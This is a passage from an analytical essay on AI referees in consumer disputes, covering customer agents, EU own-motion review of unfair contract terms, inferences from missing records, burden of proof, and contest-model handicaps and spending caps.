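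A loyal agent also needs access to the facts. The customer's account on the firm's website may list past calls, but the firm can block the customer's agent from logging in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes how platforms already block agents, sometimes secretly, through technical barriers and terms of service. In a US case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a standard is emerging that requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. The paper argues instead that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and that a platform should restrict agents only as far as needed to prevent concrete harms.

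An AI referee could, without waiting for the law to change, require any firm that uses its service to let a customer's agent read whatever the customer could read. The agent would then have access to the list of calls, but not to the recording unless customers can play recordings themselves.

### Matching agents of similar capability

Another way to deal with the gap is to keep strong and weak agents apart. Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses, independent services that would carry agents' transactions and monitor them for fraud, collusion and manipulation. A user could tell the clearinghouse to allow deals only with agents of the same capability level. Kapoor and colleagues suggest this might also slow an arms race, presumably because a stronger agent is worth less if fewer people will deal with it.

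*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which shares two authors with that proposal, is more doubtful. It lists baseline services and matching as possible remedies for unequal agents, but says a solution probably won't come easily. It doesn't explain why in detail, but some of the reasons are fairly clear.

The clearinghouse would need a measure of capability, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that a general ranking of models won't work. A label on the model would also leave out how many agents are behind it and what data they can search. Agents could appear weaker than they are. Matching could also confine people with weak agents to trading with one another, and having fewer sellers to choose from would hurt them more than overpaying by a few dollars.

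In a dispute, the only way to match the two sides' agents is to change one of them. The referee's operator could supply both sides with the same model and require them to use it. That would equalise drafting during the case, but a firm could still prepare its file beforehand with any agent it liked. Giving the customer a better agent is simpler and much easier to enforce.

### The $4,000 dispute with an assigned agent

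Suppose the operator assigns the customer an agent about as good as the firm's. The agent interviews the customer and learns that they phoned the firm during a lunch break in the last week of the month. It then asks for the phone bill, which the customer hadn't thought to check, and finds an eleven-minute call to the firm's support line two days before the renewal.

The agent then reads the contract, argues that the clause on written notice is unfair, and asks the referee to order the release of the recording. When the firm offers $1,000 to settle, the agent can explain that this is low for a claim supported by a phone bill. It also answers every point in the firm's eight pages within the ten business days, which the customer would have struggled to do after work.

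An advocate also helps customers who are wrong, and the referee has to allow for that. In the earlier example of a thousand disputes, the tilted referee found for 60% of the 300 customers who were right and 5% of the 700 who were wrong, making 155 mistakes. Suppose assigned agents raise the 60% to 75% (these numbers are also invented). If they also raise the 5% to 8%, mistakes fall to 131, but if they raise it to 12%, mistakes rise to 159. Because customers who are wrong outnumber those who are right by seven to three, the agents improve accuracy only if the first rate rises by more than two and a third times as many percentage points as the second.

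Whether help favors parties who are telling the truth depends on the kind of help. If a party claims to have phoned, better prose makes the claim more persuasive even if it is false, while a search for phone bills mostly helps if the call took place. An operator should therefore want an agent that is good at finding evidence, and should keep the step that restates both sides' arguments plainly.

The firm's experience is harder to match, because a newly assigned agent has none, however capable its model is. But the service that supplies the agents could learn from representing hundreds of customers against the same firm, which would make it a repeat player too. It could notice, for example, that the firm's log often omits calls, or that the firm usually raises its first offer. In 1974, Galanter similarly suggested organising one-shotters into groups that could act like repeat players. The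 service would have to keep each customer's confidences while it learned, and it shouldn't sacrifice one customer's settlement to win a useful ruling for the rest. It would also work best with many customers, which conflicts with the case for having several competing providers.

Some disadvantages would remain even with a perfect agent, such as the customer's need for money and the contract that the firm's lawyers wrote. The phone bill proves that a call took place, but only the recording can show what was said. The agent can ask for the recording but can't make the firm hand it over. If the firm replies that it deletes recordings after 90 days, the agent has no more evidence to find, and the result depends on how the referee treats the missing recording.

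## Own-motion inquiry and the burden of proof

The customer in the $4,000 dispute could lose because of a clause that nobody has challenged or a recording that nobody can find. Without a good agent, the customer would probably never argue that the clause requiring written notice is unfair. The AI referee can still examine the clause through own-motion (or *ex officio*) review, which means considering a point that neither party raised. The referee also needs to decide what the recording's absence proves, and it needs a rule on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact stays unproved.

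### Clauses that nobody challenged

Judges in the European Union must already review consumer contracts in this way, under a doctrine that began with a dispute in Spain. In the mid-1990s, five people there bought encyclopaedias on instalments and then failed to pay. The sellers sued in Barcelona, where they had their main offices, because the contracts sent all disputes to the courts there. None of the buyers lived in the city. The Barcelona judge doubted that this clause was valid and, before the buyers had received notice of the claims, asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, whether a judge could raise the doubt unprompted. The court ruled that a judge could in *Murciano Quintero* (2000), which lawyers usually call Océano after one of the sellers.

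Under a 1993 EU directive, an unfair term in a consumer contract doesn't bind the consumer. A term is unfair if the parties didn't negotiate it individually and, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The court reasoned that this protection would often fail if consumers had to invoke it themselves, because they may not know the law and a lawyer can cost more than the sum in dispute. It said that only "positive action unconnected with the actual parties to the contract" could correct the imbalance.

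The court also hoped to deter firms from using such clauses, which matters most with firms that appear in many disputes. Suppose a firm relies on an invalid clause in a thousand disputes, and 50 customers object to it. If the referee considers only what the parties argue, the firm keeps the benefit of the clause in the other 950.

Océano allowed judges to examine unfair contract terms on their own motion, and by 2009 the court required them to, according to its fact sheet *Unfair Terms* (2023). The 2009 case involved a Hungarian phone customer on an invalidity allowance, whose contract would have made her defend a lawsuit in a court 275 km from home. A judge who has the necessary facts and law must examine the term. If it is unfair, the judge must refuse to apply it unless the consumer, once informed, wants to keep it.

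This kind of review almost always helps the consumer, because firms write the contracts. It is still compatible with neutrality, because it makes decisions depend more on the merits and gives no advantage to a customer whose contract is fair. The rule against unfair terms is part of the law, and a customer who has never heard of it has the same right to its protection as one with a lawyer.

Two rulings from 2025 show how late in a case a judge may still have to step in. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bankrupt consumer* (2025) concerns a Polish man who went bankrupt owing money on a mortgage indexed to the Swiss franc. He had acknowledged all the claims against him, and a supervisory judge had approved the list of them. The bankruptcy court then noticed terms that might make the whole loan void. Polish law allowed it only to send the question back to the supervisory judge, but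 the Court of Justice held that the bankruptcy court had to examine the terms itself.

Wiszkier had acknowledged the debts without a lawyer and probably didn't know he could object, according to the commentary *Polish bankruptcy law fails consumers with unfair loan terms* (2025). While he waited, the bankruptcy estate kept withholding part of his salary, often at a higher rate than a repayment plan would require. The court therefore held that the bankruptcy judge must be able to reduce the deductions in the meantime. An AI referee could similarly bar the firm from collecting the $4,000 while it decides the case. That would also reduce the pressure to settle on a customer who is short of cash.

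The second ruling, *CR and TP v Soledil Srl* (2025), concerned a 1998 contract for a property in Italy. Two buyers had made an advance payment under a clause that let the seller keep the money if they didn't complete the purchase, and they never completed it. The dispute went through an arbitral tribunal and several courts before the buyers argued, on their second appeal to Italy's supreme court, that the clause was unfair. Italian law treated the point as already settled, although no court had examined it. The Court of Justice held that the Italian rule couldn't prevent a judge from examining it.

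### The limits of own-motion review

A judge's own-motion inquiry must stay within the dispute before the court. Györgyné Lintner sued her bank over terms that let it change her loan contract unilaterally, and a Hungarian appeal court told the trial court to examine other terms too, including some on fees and termination. In *Györgyné Lintner v UniCredit Bank Hungary Zrt* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the duty to examine terms to those connected with the subject matter of the dispute, meaning the result the party seeks and the legal grounds it gives. In the $4,000 dispute, the clause on written notice falls within that limit, but a clause about late fees on another service doesn't.

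Within the limit, if the file raises "serious doubts" about a connected term but doesn't settle them, the judge must ask the parties for explanations or documents. Józon (2023), in *The 'Ex Officio' Doctrine of the CJEU Revisited*, complains that the CJEU has never given concrete guidance on what counts as a serious doubt. An AI referee's operator would have to supply that guidance, for example by listing the kinds of clause that always trigger a question.

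Both sides must also be able to comment. In *Banif Plus Bank Zrt v Csaba Csipai* (2013), a borrower had stopped paying, and the bank demanded every remaining instalment, including future interest and an insurance fee. The Hungarian judge told both parties that the clause allowing this looked unfair and invited their views. The borrower accepted that he owed the capital, the bank defended the clause, and the judge calculated the debt without it. The Court of Justice approved this procedure. The judge could raise the point without waiting for the borrower to ask for help, but had to give the bank a chance to answer it.

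A final judgment can end the review only if one took place. The judge must have given at least brief reasons and told the consumer that the time for a challenge was limited, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) explains. In an earlier Spanish case, a judge's check of a mortgage contract didn't count because the decision didn't mention it. Once a third party has bought the home, though, the former owner can seek only compensation. The law also doesn't fully protect a consumer who does nothing at all, but the buyers in Soledil had taken part at every stage.

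An AI referee can easily meet these conditions by adding a line to each award that lists the clauses it examined, its conclusion on each, and the deadline for a challenge.

The duty also weakens when the imbalance does. Some consumers sell or assign their claims to specialist companies, and in one Polish case the company kept half of whatever it recovered. The consumer wasn't a party to the company's suit against the bank, so there was no consumer to protect from a stronger opponent. The judge therefore had no EU duty to examine the agreement between the consumer and the company, which was in any case outside the dispute, according to *On the assignability of consumer claims under credit contracts* (2025). But a consumer who has help keeps the protection. Hungarian law required Lintner to have a lawyer, and the court made no exception for that. By analogy, a referee should keep checking clauses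 even when the customer has an AI agent, because the agent may miss unfair ones.

Courts sometimes act unprompted in the firm's favour as well. When a loan contract is void, the bank must return the borrower's payments and the borrower must return the capital. In September 2026 the Court of Justice allowed judges to set one debt off against the other without a request, according to NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026). This could help a bank whose lawyers forgot to ask for it.

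The doctrine binds national courts but not private arbitrators. In Mostaza Claro (2006), however, the Court of Justice held that a judge reviewing an arbitration award must be able to annul it over an unfair arbitration clause, even if the consumer never objected to the clause during the arbitration. An AI arbitrator that ignores such a clause may therefore produce awards that courts annul.

### What a missing record proves

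A firm's failure to produce a record can itself be evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on information from a party with a stake in the decision, which can hide evidence but can't forge it. A sophisticated decision-maker will assume that whatever the party holds back would hurt its case.

A referee that is sceptical of silence can get parties to disclose nearly everything. Suppose a firm's records may show that it owes a customer $0, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000, each equally likely, and the referee awards its best estimate of the debt. If firms never produced their records, the referee would award $2,000, so a firm that owes $0 or $1,000 would produce its records to pay less. The remaining silent firms would then owe $3,000 on average, so a firm that owes $2,000 would produce its records too.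 That would raise the average to $3,500, so a firm that owes $3,000 would do the same. Only a firm that owes $4,000 gains nothing by producing its records, and if it stays silent, the referee will correctly award $4,000 against it.

This works only if the referee knows that the records exist, the firm can produce them cheaply, and the firm expects the referee to draw the inference. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between interested parties can make up for a decision-maker's naivety, because one side will reveal what the other hides, but that doesn't help a customer who can't get the recording.

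Real firms are less predictable than this, so the inference should be a matter of degree. Suppose the referee starts out thinking that the customer is as likely to be right as wrong. The firm would produce its logs with probability 0.95 if they helped it and 0.10 if they hurt it. It therefore stays silent with probability 0.90 when the customer is right and 0.05 when the customer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the customer is right, given the firm's silence, is

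(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

So silence alone raises the customer's case from 50% to about 95%. The same formula gives very different answers for other parties. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts from 50%.

| Who stays silent | Chance of producing the record if it helps them | Chance if it hurts them | Chance that the customer is right, given silence |
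|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a good archive | 0.95 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Firm with a patchy archive | 0.70 | 0.10 | 75% |
| Firm that has deleted all its recordings | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Customer with no access to the firm's records | 0.05 | 0 | 49% |
| Customer who could easily download a phone bill | 0.80 | 0 | 17% |

Silence from a customer who has no access to the records proves almost nothing, because that customer would be silent whether or not the records supported their claim. But a customer who could download a phone bill in two minutes and doesn't should lose credibility, for the same reason as a firm that withholds its logs. A single rule can treat these unequal parties fairly, so long as the referee applies it to what each of them could have produced.

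The referee should ask for a record before drawing a conclusion from a party's failure to produce it. A firm that has handled a thousand cases knows that the call log matters. A customer may not have thought of the phone bill, so the 0.80 in the table would be much too high for a customer who hadn't been asked for it.

### Who bears the risk of a missing record

If the firm deletes every recording after 90 days, the missing recording is not evidence of what the customer said, because it would be missing whatever the customer said. The referee may still be at 50% after considering everything else, and then the burden of proof determines who gets the $4,000.

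There is a good case for putting that burden on the firm. It chose the 90 days without giving the customer a say, it knows that customers dispute renewals, and it can store a phone call for next to nothing. If the firm loses whenever the records are missing, it will keep better records. Putting the burden on the customer would not have this effect, because the customer does not control what the firm keeps.

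The cost of proof matters even when neither side has destroyed evidence. Sobel (1985), in *Disclosure of Evidence and Resolution of Disputes*, studied disputes where proof is expensive, so who must prove a point affects what evidence the parties present. If the firm can find a call log for $5, but the customer would have to spend $300 to prove the same call another way, putting the burden of proof on the customer will leave many true claims unproved.

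A referee can do its own investigation or rely on what two self-interested parties choose to present. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two approaches in a model. Relying on the parties worked better, even when the arbitrator could find out as much as the parties knew on average, because the arbitrator could put the burden of proof on the party with better access to evidence.

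Suppose the customer is right half the time. The firm can prove it is right in 90% of the cases where it is, but the customer can do so in only 50%. A referee that investigates alone finds the truth in 70% of cases, the average of the two.

| Procedure | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The referee investigates alone and tosses a coin if it finds nothing | 15% |
| The parties present evidence, and the customer loses if nobody proves anything | 25% |
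| The parties present evidence, and the firm loses if nobody proves anything | 5% |

The 5% are the cases in which the firm is right but can't prove it. Who bears the burden of proof changes the error rate fivefold here, and putting it on the wrong party leads to more errors than having no help from the parties. If both sides could prove a good case 70% of the time, the party-led procedure would also get 15% wrong, so in this simple version its whole advantage comes from the gap in the parties' ability to prove a good case.

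An AI referee can combine the two procedures by letting the parties present their evidence and then investigating whatever is still unclear. If its own inquiry again succeeded 70% of the time, the 5% would fall to 1.5%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the referee usually won't be able to find a log that the firm has lost.

Firms sometimes delete records for innocent reasons. European data protection law bars them from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and a firm that complied could reasonably feel cheated if it lost a case as a result. US federal courts may only tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable if a party meant to deprive its opponent of them, and carelessness leads to milder measures. An AI referee's operator can avoid much of the problem by announcing a rule in advance. The rule could require firms that use the service to keep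 recordings of cancellation calls for, say, six months after the renewal date, and customers to complain within the same period.

### The state against the citizen

The gap between a government and a citizen can be far larger than the one in the $4,000 dispute, and the law has long put extra duties on the government. The best known is the criminal standard of proof. In English and American courts, the prosecution must generally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

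Some arithmetic shows the effect. If convicting an innocent person is *n* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above *n*/(*n* + 1). For *n* = 1, this gives the civil threshold of 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and *n* = 10 gives about 91%. (Courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.)

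This handicap applies regardless of the parties' capabilities. A billionaire with better lawyers than the prosecutor gets the same benefit of the doubt, because convicting an innocent billionaire is as wrong as convicting any other innocent person. The handicap is therefore a poor model for the $4,000 dispute, where the law treats a mistake in either direction as about equally bad.

The prosecution's duty to disclose evidence addresses the gap more directly. The police can search homes and order laboratory tests, and the accused can't. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not withhold material evidence that favours the accused. English prosecutors must also disclose material that could undermine their own case or help the defence. The accused has no matching duty to hand over proof of guilt. American juries may not treat a defendant's silence at trial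 as evidence against them, though English juries sometimes may.

A weakness of disclosure is that the prosecutor decides what counts as helpful to the defence. In a dispute over an overpaid benefit, for example, a referee could instead require the agency to upload its whole file and let the citizen's agent search it. This was impractical when a person had to read 3,000 pages, but it is much less so for an AI agent.

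Australia's model litigant rules also restrict how its federal government may use its advantages in civil cases. Agencies must pay legitimate claims without making people sue, must not exploit an opponent's lack of resources, and must not rely on technical defences unless the government's interests would otherwise suffer. They may still defend themselves firmly. A version of these rules would suit large firms that use an AI referee. The rule on technical defences, for instance, would have helped Mark Barton if it had bound the law firm he was suing.

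The model litigant rules are hard to enforce because an opponent generally can't raise a breach in court. They didn't prevent Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and told them to explain any difference or repay their benefits. People with irregular work often had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove debts they had never owed. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The state should have borne the risk of missing records rather than the citizen, because it had far more power to obtain them from employers.

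A recent European case is an example of the right approach to inquiry and the burden of proof. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says that Greek authorities sent him back out to sea a few hours after he reached a Greek island, in an operation involving the EU border agency Frontex. He sued Frontex for damages. His evidence was his own statement, a press article with two videos, and four photographs, and he asked the EU's General Court to order Frontex to produce its documents. The General Court refused and dismissed the case because he hadn't conclusively proved that he was present during the operation.

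On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union set that decision aside. People in Hamoudi's position can hardly collect evidence at the time, while Frontex is likely to have relevant information. If they had to supply conclusive proof, Frontex would in practice be immune. So the claimant need only provide prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would support the claim if nobody rebutted it. The court must then investigate, including by getting the relevant information from Frontex, and if nobody rebuts the evidence, it must treat the fact as proved.

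The ruling concerns fundamental rights and very vulnerable people, so it doesn't extend to billing disputes, but its steps would work there. The customer's phone bill is enough for the referee to ask the firm for the recording and notes of the call. If the firm produces nothing, the referee accepts that the customer cancelled. The court also held that judges can't adopt a general rule that a claimant's own statement is weak evidence. That is a useful warning for an AI referee, which might otherwise always prefer a firm's tidy account log to a customer's word.

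### What can go wrong

An honest firm can lose its records, and a referee that is sceptical of missing records will then wrongly rule against it. In the earlier example of a thousand disputes, 300 customers are right. Suppose the referee follows the logs when the firm produces them and finds for the customer when it doesn't. A firm with the good archive in the table fails to produce logs in 35 of the 700 cases where the customer is wrong, so the referee makes 35 mistakes, compared with 155 for the tilted referee. With the patchy archive, the referee makes 210 mistakes, all against a firm that was in the right.

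Finding for the firm whenever it is silent would be even worse, with 270 mistakes. So a referee with a patchy archive should treat silence as one piece of evidence among others. It also has to know how patchy the archive is. The operator could find out by occasionally requesting a random sample of old calls and counting how many the firm can produce. The firm wouldn't know in advance which calls the operator would choose.

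AI agents make invented claims a bigger worry. If firms always lost when a recording was missing, people could claim to have phoned on a day for which they knew no recording existed, and their agents could file thousands of such claims. These false claims would also weaken the inference from silence. With the good archive, the chance that the customer is right, given silence, is 89% if 30% of claims are true. It falls to 67% if only 10% are true and to 49% if 5% are, at which point the referee should no longer find for the customer on silence alone.

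Requiring some initial evidence reduces this problem, but the evidence has to be hard to make up. The Court of Justice found Hamoudi's statement credible partly because it was detailed, specific and consistent, but an AI agent can write a statement like that about a phone call that never happened. A phone bill that comes directly from the phone company is much better evidence, and the referee could ask for one before putting any burden on the firm.

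A referee that investigates also risks building one side's case. Józon describes the objection that an active judge endangers impartiality and takes control of the case away from the parties. She also describes a middle position, in which the judge may act in the public interest if this is done openly and both sides can comment. American courts are warier. In United States v. Sineneng-Smith (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned an appeal decision because the appeal judges had introduced a new argument and asked outside groups to brief it. However, the defendant had competent lawyers, and the Court had noted in an earlier case that when courts depart from the usual practice of leaving the arguments to the parties in criminal cases, they usually do so to protect people without a lawyer.

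Letting both sides comment may not be enough, because the referee may still favour its own theory. The operator could have one AI system write the questions and collect the documents, and a separate one decide the case without knowing which side's case had the gap that prompted each question. The questions should allow for either answer. A request for "the recording in which the customer cancelled" assumes that the customer cancelled, when the referee is supposed to find out whether they did.

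The operator should also record which party each inquiry helps. Reviews of contract terms will nearly always favour the customer, so they should be counted separately. Factual inquiries should sometimes hurt the customer. If most customers were wrong, yet 98 out of 100 requests for records helped the customer, the most likely explanation would be that the referee was asking only when it expected the answer to help the customer.

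## Handicaps and spending caps in disputes

Suppose the referee in the $4,000 dispute has asked for the recording, checked the contract and heard both sides. The firm may still win simply because its agent argues better. The referee could try to cancel that advantage with a handicap, a rule that counts the firm's effort for less or the customer's for more. It could also give the customer a head start (a fixed bonus before the contest begins) or impose a spending cap, which limits what either side may put into the dispute. Economists have studied all three for decades, mostly with sport, lobbying and university admissions in mind.

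### What a handicap does to the odds

The usual tool is a contest model. Let *F* be the firm's effort, *C* the customer's effort, and *w* the weight that the referee puts on the customer's effort. The firm's chance of winning is

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *wC*).

Call the stake 1, and suppose that a unit of effort costs the firm 1 and the customer 4. (The numbers are invented, but a repeat player with a good agent and a thousand old briefs to reuse should have lower costs.)

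An extra unit of effort raises the firm's chance by *p*(1 − *p*)/*F*. The firm adds effort until this gain falls to the cost of a unit, which is 1, so *F* = *p*(1 − *p*). The customer gains *p*(1 − *p*)/*C* per unit, and each unit costs the customer 4, so 4*C* = *p*(1 − *p*). Both sides therefore spend the same amount, but the firm gets four times as much effort for its money. Substituting *F* = 4*C* into the formula for *p* gives *p* = 4/(4 + *w*).

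If the two cases are equally good, the results for a $4,000 stake are:

| | No handicap (*w* = 1) | Customer's effort counts fourfold (*w* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's chance of winning | 80% | 50% |
| Spending by each side | $640 | $1,000 |
| Total spending, as a share of the stake | 32% | 50% |
| Customer's average gain after costs | $160 | $1,000 |
| Firm's average gain after costs | $2,560 | $1,000 |

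The handicap evens the odds but makes the parties spend more on the dispute, because effort is worth most when the result is close. An agent that cut the customer's costs from 4 to 1 would change every number in the table as the handicap does, so helping the customer and handicapping the firm are equivalent in this model. They differ in a real dispute because a better agent may find new evidence, such as a phone bill, while the handicap only makes the referee give more weight to the customer's existing arguments.

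In some models, unequal parties don't spend less. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found no robust theoretical basis for the idea that a mismatch reduces total effort. In one of their examples, total effort rises as the players become less equal. The 80% and 50% figures are a little more reliable than the spending figures, but all of them are illustrations rather than forecasts.

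### Adding the merits

Now suppose the customer has the better case, so that the firm would win only 30% of the time if both sides made the same effort. The firm still gets four times as much effort for its money, and its chance becomes

*p* = (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × *w*).

Without a handicap, the firm wins about 63% of the time. With the correct weight of 4, it wins 30%, as it would against an equally able opponent. If the referee overestimates the gap and uses a weight of 8, the firm wins about 18%.

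The correct weight passes the swapped-agent test because trading agents would no longer change the odds, but it can still produce more mistakes. One example is the same thousand disputes, with 300 customers in the right and 700 in the wrong, assuming that the better case wins 70% of the time at equal effort.

| Weight on the customer's effort | Firm wins when the customer is right | Firm wins when the firm is right | Mistakes per 1,000 disputes |
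|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no handicap) | 63% | 90% | 257 |
| 4 (correct) | 30% | 70% | 300 |
| 8 (too high) | 18% | 54% | 376 |

Without a handicap, 189 of the mistakes hurt customers and 68 hurt the firm. With the correct weight, 90 hurt customers and 210 hurt the firm. The firm's better agent was helping it in every case, including the 700 it deserved to win, and the weight removes that help in all of them. With these numbers, the handicap reduces total mistakes only if customers are right in more than 38% of disputes.

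The underlying problem is that this referee gets 30% of cases wrong even when the parties are equally able. A good judge wants the better case to win every time, but the contest model includes no such judge. Here, getting better at recognising a good case would prevent far more mistakes than any adjustment for skill. If the better case won 95% of the time at equal effort, the referee would make only 61 mistakes with no handicap, and a weight of 4 would reduce them to 50.

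The model also leaves out settlement and treats all effort alike. A court wants the parties to put effort into finding a recording, but it gains little from their drafting a twentieth version of the same argument.

### What the theory tries to maximise

Most research on handicaps assumes that a contest's organiser wants as much total effort as possible, which is not a court's aim. The assumption makes sense for a sports league, or for a university that wants applicants to study. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) make the same assumption in their survey of the field, *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, but they say that the aim is highly questionable where effort wastes resources. In a billing dispute, a rule that raises both sides' spending from $640 to $1,000 makes things worse unless the money buys better evidence.

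If the aim is to get the most effort from two players, the best handicap gives each an even chance of winning. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, prove this for a wide class of contests. A player who expects to lose gives up and one who expects to win relaxes, so both try hardest when their chances are equal.

Their results change if there are more players or the organiser has a different aim. With three or more players, an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible may do best to favour the stronger ones, provided that effort has only a weak influence on who wins. Extra favour then does little to motivate the weak players, and the strong ones have a smaller advantage, so they are less likely to relax.

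If the organiser cares only about the winner's effort, as a company might when it wants the best-prepared new chief executive, the stronger player should win more often even when there are only two players. With costs of 1 and 4, the best weight for this aim under the formulas above is about 2.4, and the firm would win 62% of the time. In the model in *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests*, an organiser with this aim may do best to give one player private information and the other a better scoring rule, which no court could do openly.

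Drugov and Ryvkin (2016) found that biasing a contest, even between equals, can make the stronger player more likely to win. That goal sounds closer to a court's, but a court's aim is for the stronger case to win, and the weaker player may have the stronger case.

Minimising total spending would be no better as an aim, because the referee could achieve it by announcing in advance that the firm always wins, which would leave nobody with a reason to spend anything.

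An organiser can also change how much effort matters by raising each side's effort to a power *r* in the formula for *p*. At *r* = 1 nothing changes, and at *r* = 0 the result is a coin toss. At *r* = 0.5, four times the effort counts only twice as much. With equally good cases, the firm then wins 67% of the time instead of 80%, and total spending falls from 32% of the stake to 22%. An AI referee does something similar when it restates both sides' arguments in a plain common form before judging them. It can do this without knowing who is stronger, but it must reduce the influence of style without reducing that of the facts.

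### What neutrality costs

If favouring the weaker player produces more effort, an organiser who refuses to favour anyone should get less of it. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) calculates this loss for two players who compete on several points at once, with a prize that depends on how many points each wins. An identity-blind rule gives the same reward for the same number of wins, whoever gets them. The alternative is a rule that sets different terms for each player. For example, it might require the stronger player to win five points out of seven and the weaker one only three.

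They found that the identity-blind rule loses no effort at all if the weaker player's costs are up to about 7.39 times the stronger player's (the exact figure is *e*²). This holds under three conditions:

- The number of points is odd and at least three.
- Effort has a fairly weak influence on each point. With *n* points, the power *r* can be at most 1/*n*.
- The organiser wants to maximise total effort.

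An extra win matters only when the other points leave the prize undecided. If the gap in capability is modest, this is most likely to happen when the players have split the other points evenly. An ordinary majority rule already places the whole reward for an extra win at an even split, so a head start would only move that reward to a split where it is less useful.

When the gap is larger, the identity-blind rule produces less effort than the best biased rule. With seven points, *r* = 1/7 and a cost ratio of about 76, for instance, it produces 72% as much. The loss approaches half as the gap grows without limit.

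This result doesn't show that identical rules are fair up to a ratio of 7.39. With three points, *r* = 1/3 and the costs of 1 and 4 from the $4,000 dispute, the organiser loses no effort under identical rules, but the firm wins 61% of points and 67% of contests against the weaker side.

A legal claimant usually has to prove every point, not just most of them. The customer has to show that they phoned, that they asked to cancel, and that a phone call was enough. Requiring several findings magnifies a gap that looks small on each one. In the same model, a customer who must win all three points succeeds less than 6% of the time, compared with 12.5% against an opponent with equal costs.

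### Head starts

A head start adds a fixed amount to the weaker side's effort. Fu and Wu prove that an organiser who wants more effort never needs one, because a suitable weight on effort can produce the same odds while eliciting more effort. This may be a reason for a court to use head starts if it wants the parties to put less effort into the dispute.

Suppose a unit of work costs the firm $1 and the customer $4, as before. If the customer gets no help, the firm does 640 units of work and the customer does 160, so each spends $640. A head start of 100 units doesn't change the odds, because the customer does 100 fewer units and saves $400. Once the head start passes 160 units, the customer stops working and the odds begin to shift in the customer's favor. At 1,000 units the odds are even, the firm spends $1,000 and the customer spends nothing. Giving the customer's work a weight of 4 also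 makes the odds even, but the two parties together spend twice as much.

The obvious drawback is that a customer with a large enough head start has no reason to look for the phone bill and submits nothing. The referee then lacks evidence it needs to decide the dispute on its merits.

People don't always ease off like this. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Players take turns, so whoever throws first never has fewer turns than the opponent. When the weaker player threw first, the favourite was about 7 percentage points less likely to win. The weaker player also scored about 0.7 points more per three darts, compared with an average gap of roughly 5 points between opponents. The favourite's play did not change significantly.

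Darts is useful here because the opponent can't interfere with a throw, so Brox and Goller could measure each player's performance separately. The head start wasn't quite random, because players throw one dart each at the centre of the board to decide who begins, and better players win this more often. They adjusted for ability, experience and other differences. A professional in front of a crowd also has reasons to try hard that a customer with a billing dispute doesn't have.

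A Brazilian public university gave applicants from state schools 30 bonus points, plus another 10 if they came from disadvantaged backgrounds. Chowdhury and colleagues report that many more of these applicants got in but their test performance did not improve significantly, while applicants from private schools did slightly better than before. In an experiment with schoolchildren, by contrast, both weights and head starts for the less skilled children raised average performance. A head start seems to reliably change who wins, but its effect on effort seems to depend on the setting.

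Fan and colleagues mention a more carefully designed New Jersey research grant, which adds 10 points for firms that haven't received certain earlier support, but only if they first reach the qualifying score. An AI referee that used a head start could copy this by requiring a dated statement and any phone records before the bonus applied. Even then, the bonus would help customers equally whether or not they had called. A bonus makes more sense for grants, where the funder may want to support newcomers, than for deciding who owes $4,000.

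Mealem and Nitzan note in *Discrimination in Contests* that handicaps, which adjust how much each side's effort counts, are hard to implement and may face legal barriers. For example, an arbitrator who openly gave an argument four times as much weight when one party made it would have trouble meeting the duty to treat the parties equally.

They consider it legally easier to tax the stronger side's prize and subsidise the weaker side's. In the $4,000 dispute, even odds would require a transfer of $2,400. The firm would collect only $1,600 if it won, while the customer would owe nothing and receive $2,400 if they won. A referee deciding a debt can't accept that, though a city dividing up a building contract might accept something like it.

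### Caps on pages, time, money and computing power

A cap applies to both sides equally, so it avoids the objection to weights. Courts already use caps. US federal courts normally limit a main appeal brief to 13,000 words, and each side in a civil case can normally question no more than ten witnesses under oath before trial.

A cap's effect depends heavily on what the referee caps and how tightly. The table uses the same contest model, with two parties who have equally good cases but pay $1 and $4 per unit of work.

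| Cap on each side | Firm's work (units) | Customer's work (units) | Firm's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 160 | 80% | $1,280 |
| $320 of spending | 320 | 80 | 80% | $640 |
| 400 units of work | 400 | 232 | 63% | about $1,330 |
| 160 units of work | 160 | 160 | 50% | $800 |

The cap on money halves the cost of the dispute but doesn't change the odds, because the firm still gets four times as much for each dollar. The tight cap on work evens the odds and also saves money. If the customer had the better case, so that the firm would win 30% of the time at equal effort, this cap would lower the firm's chance to 30%. The referee can set the cap without knowing that the gap is 4, as long as the cap is low enough for both sides to reach.

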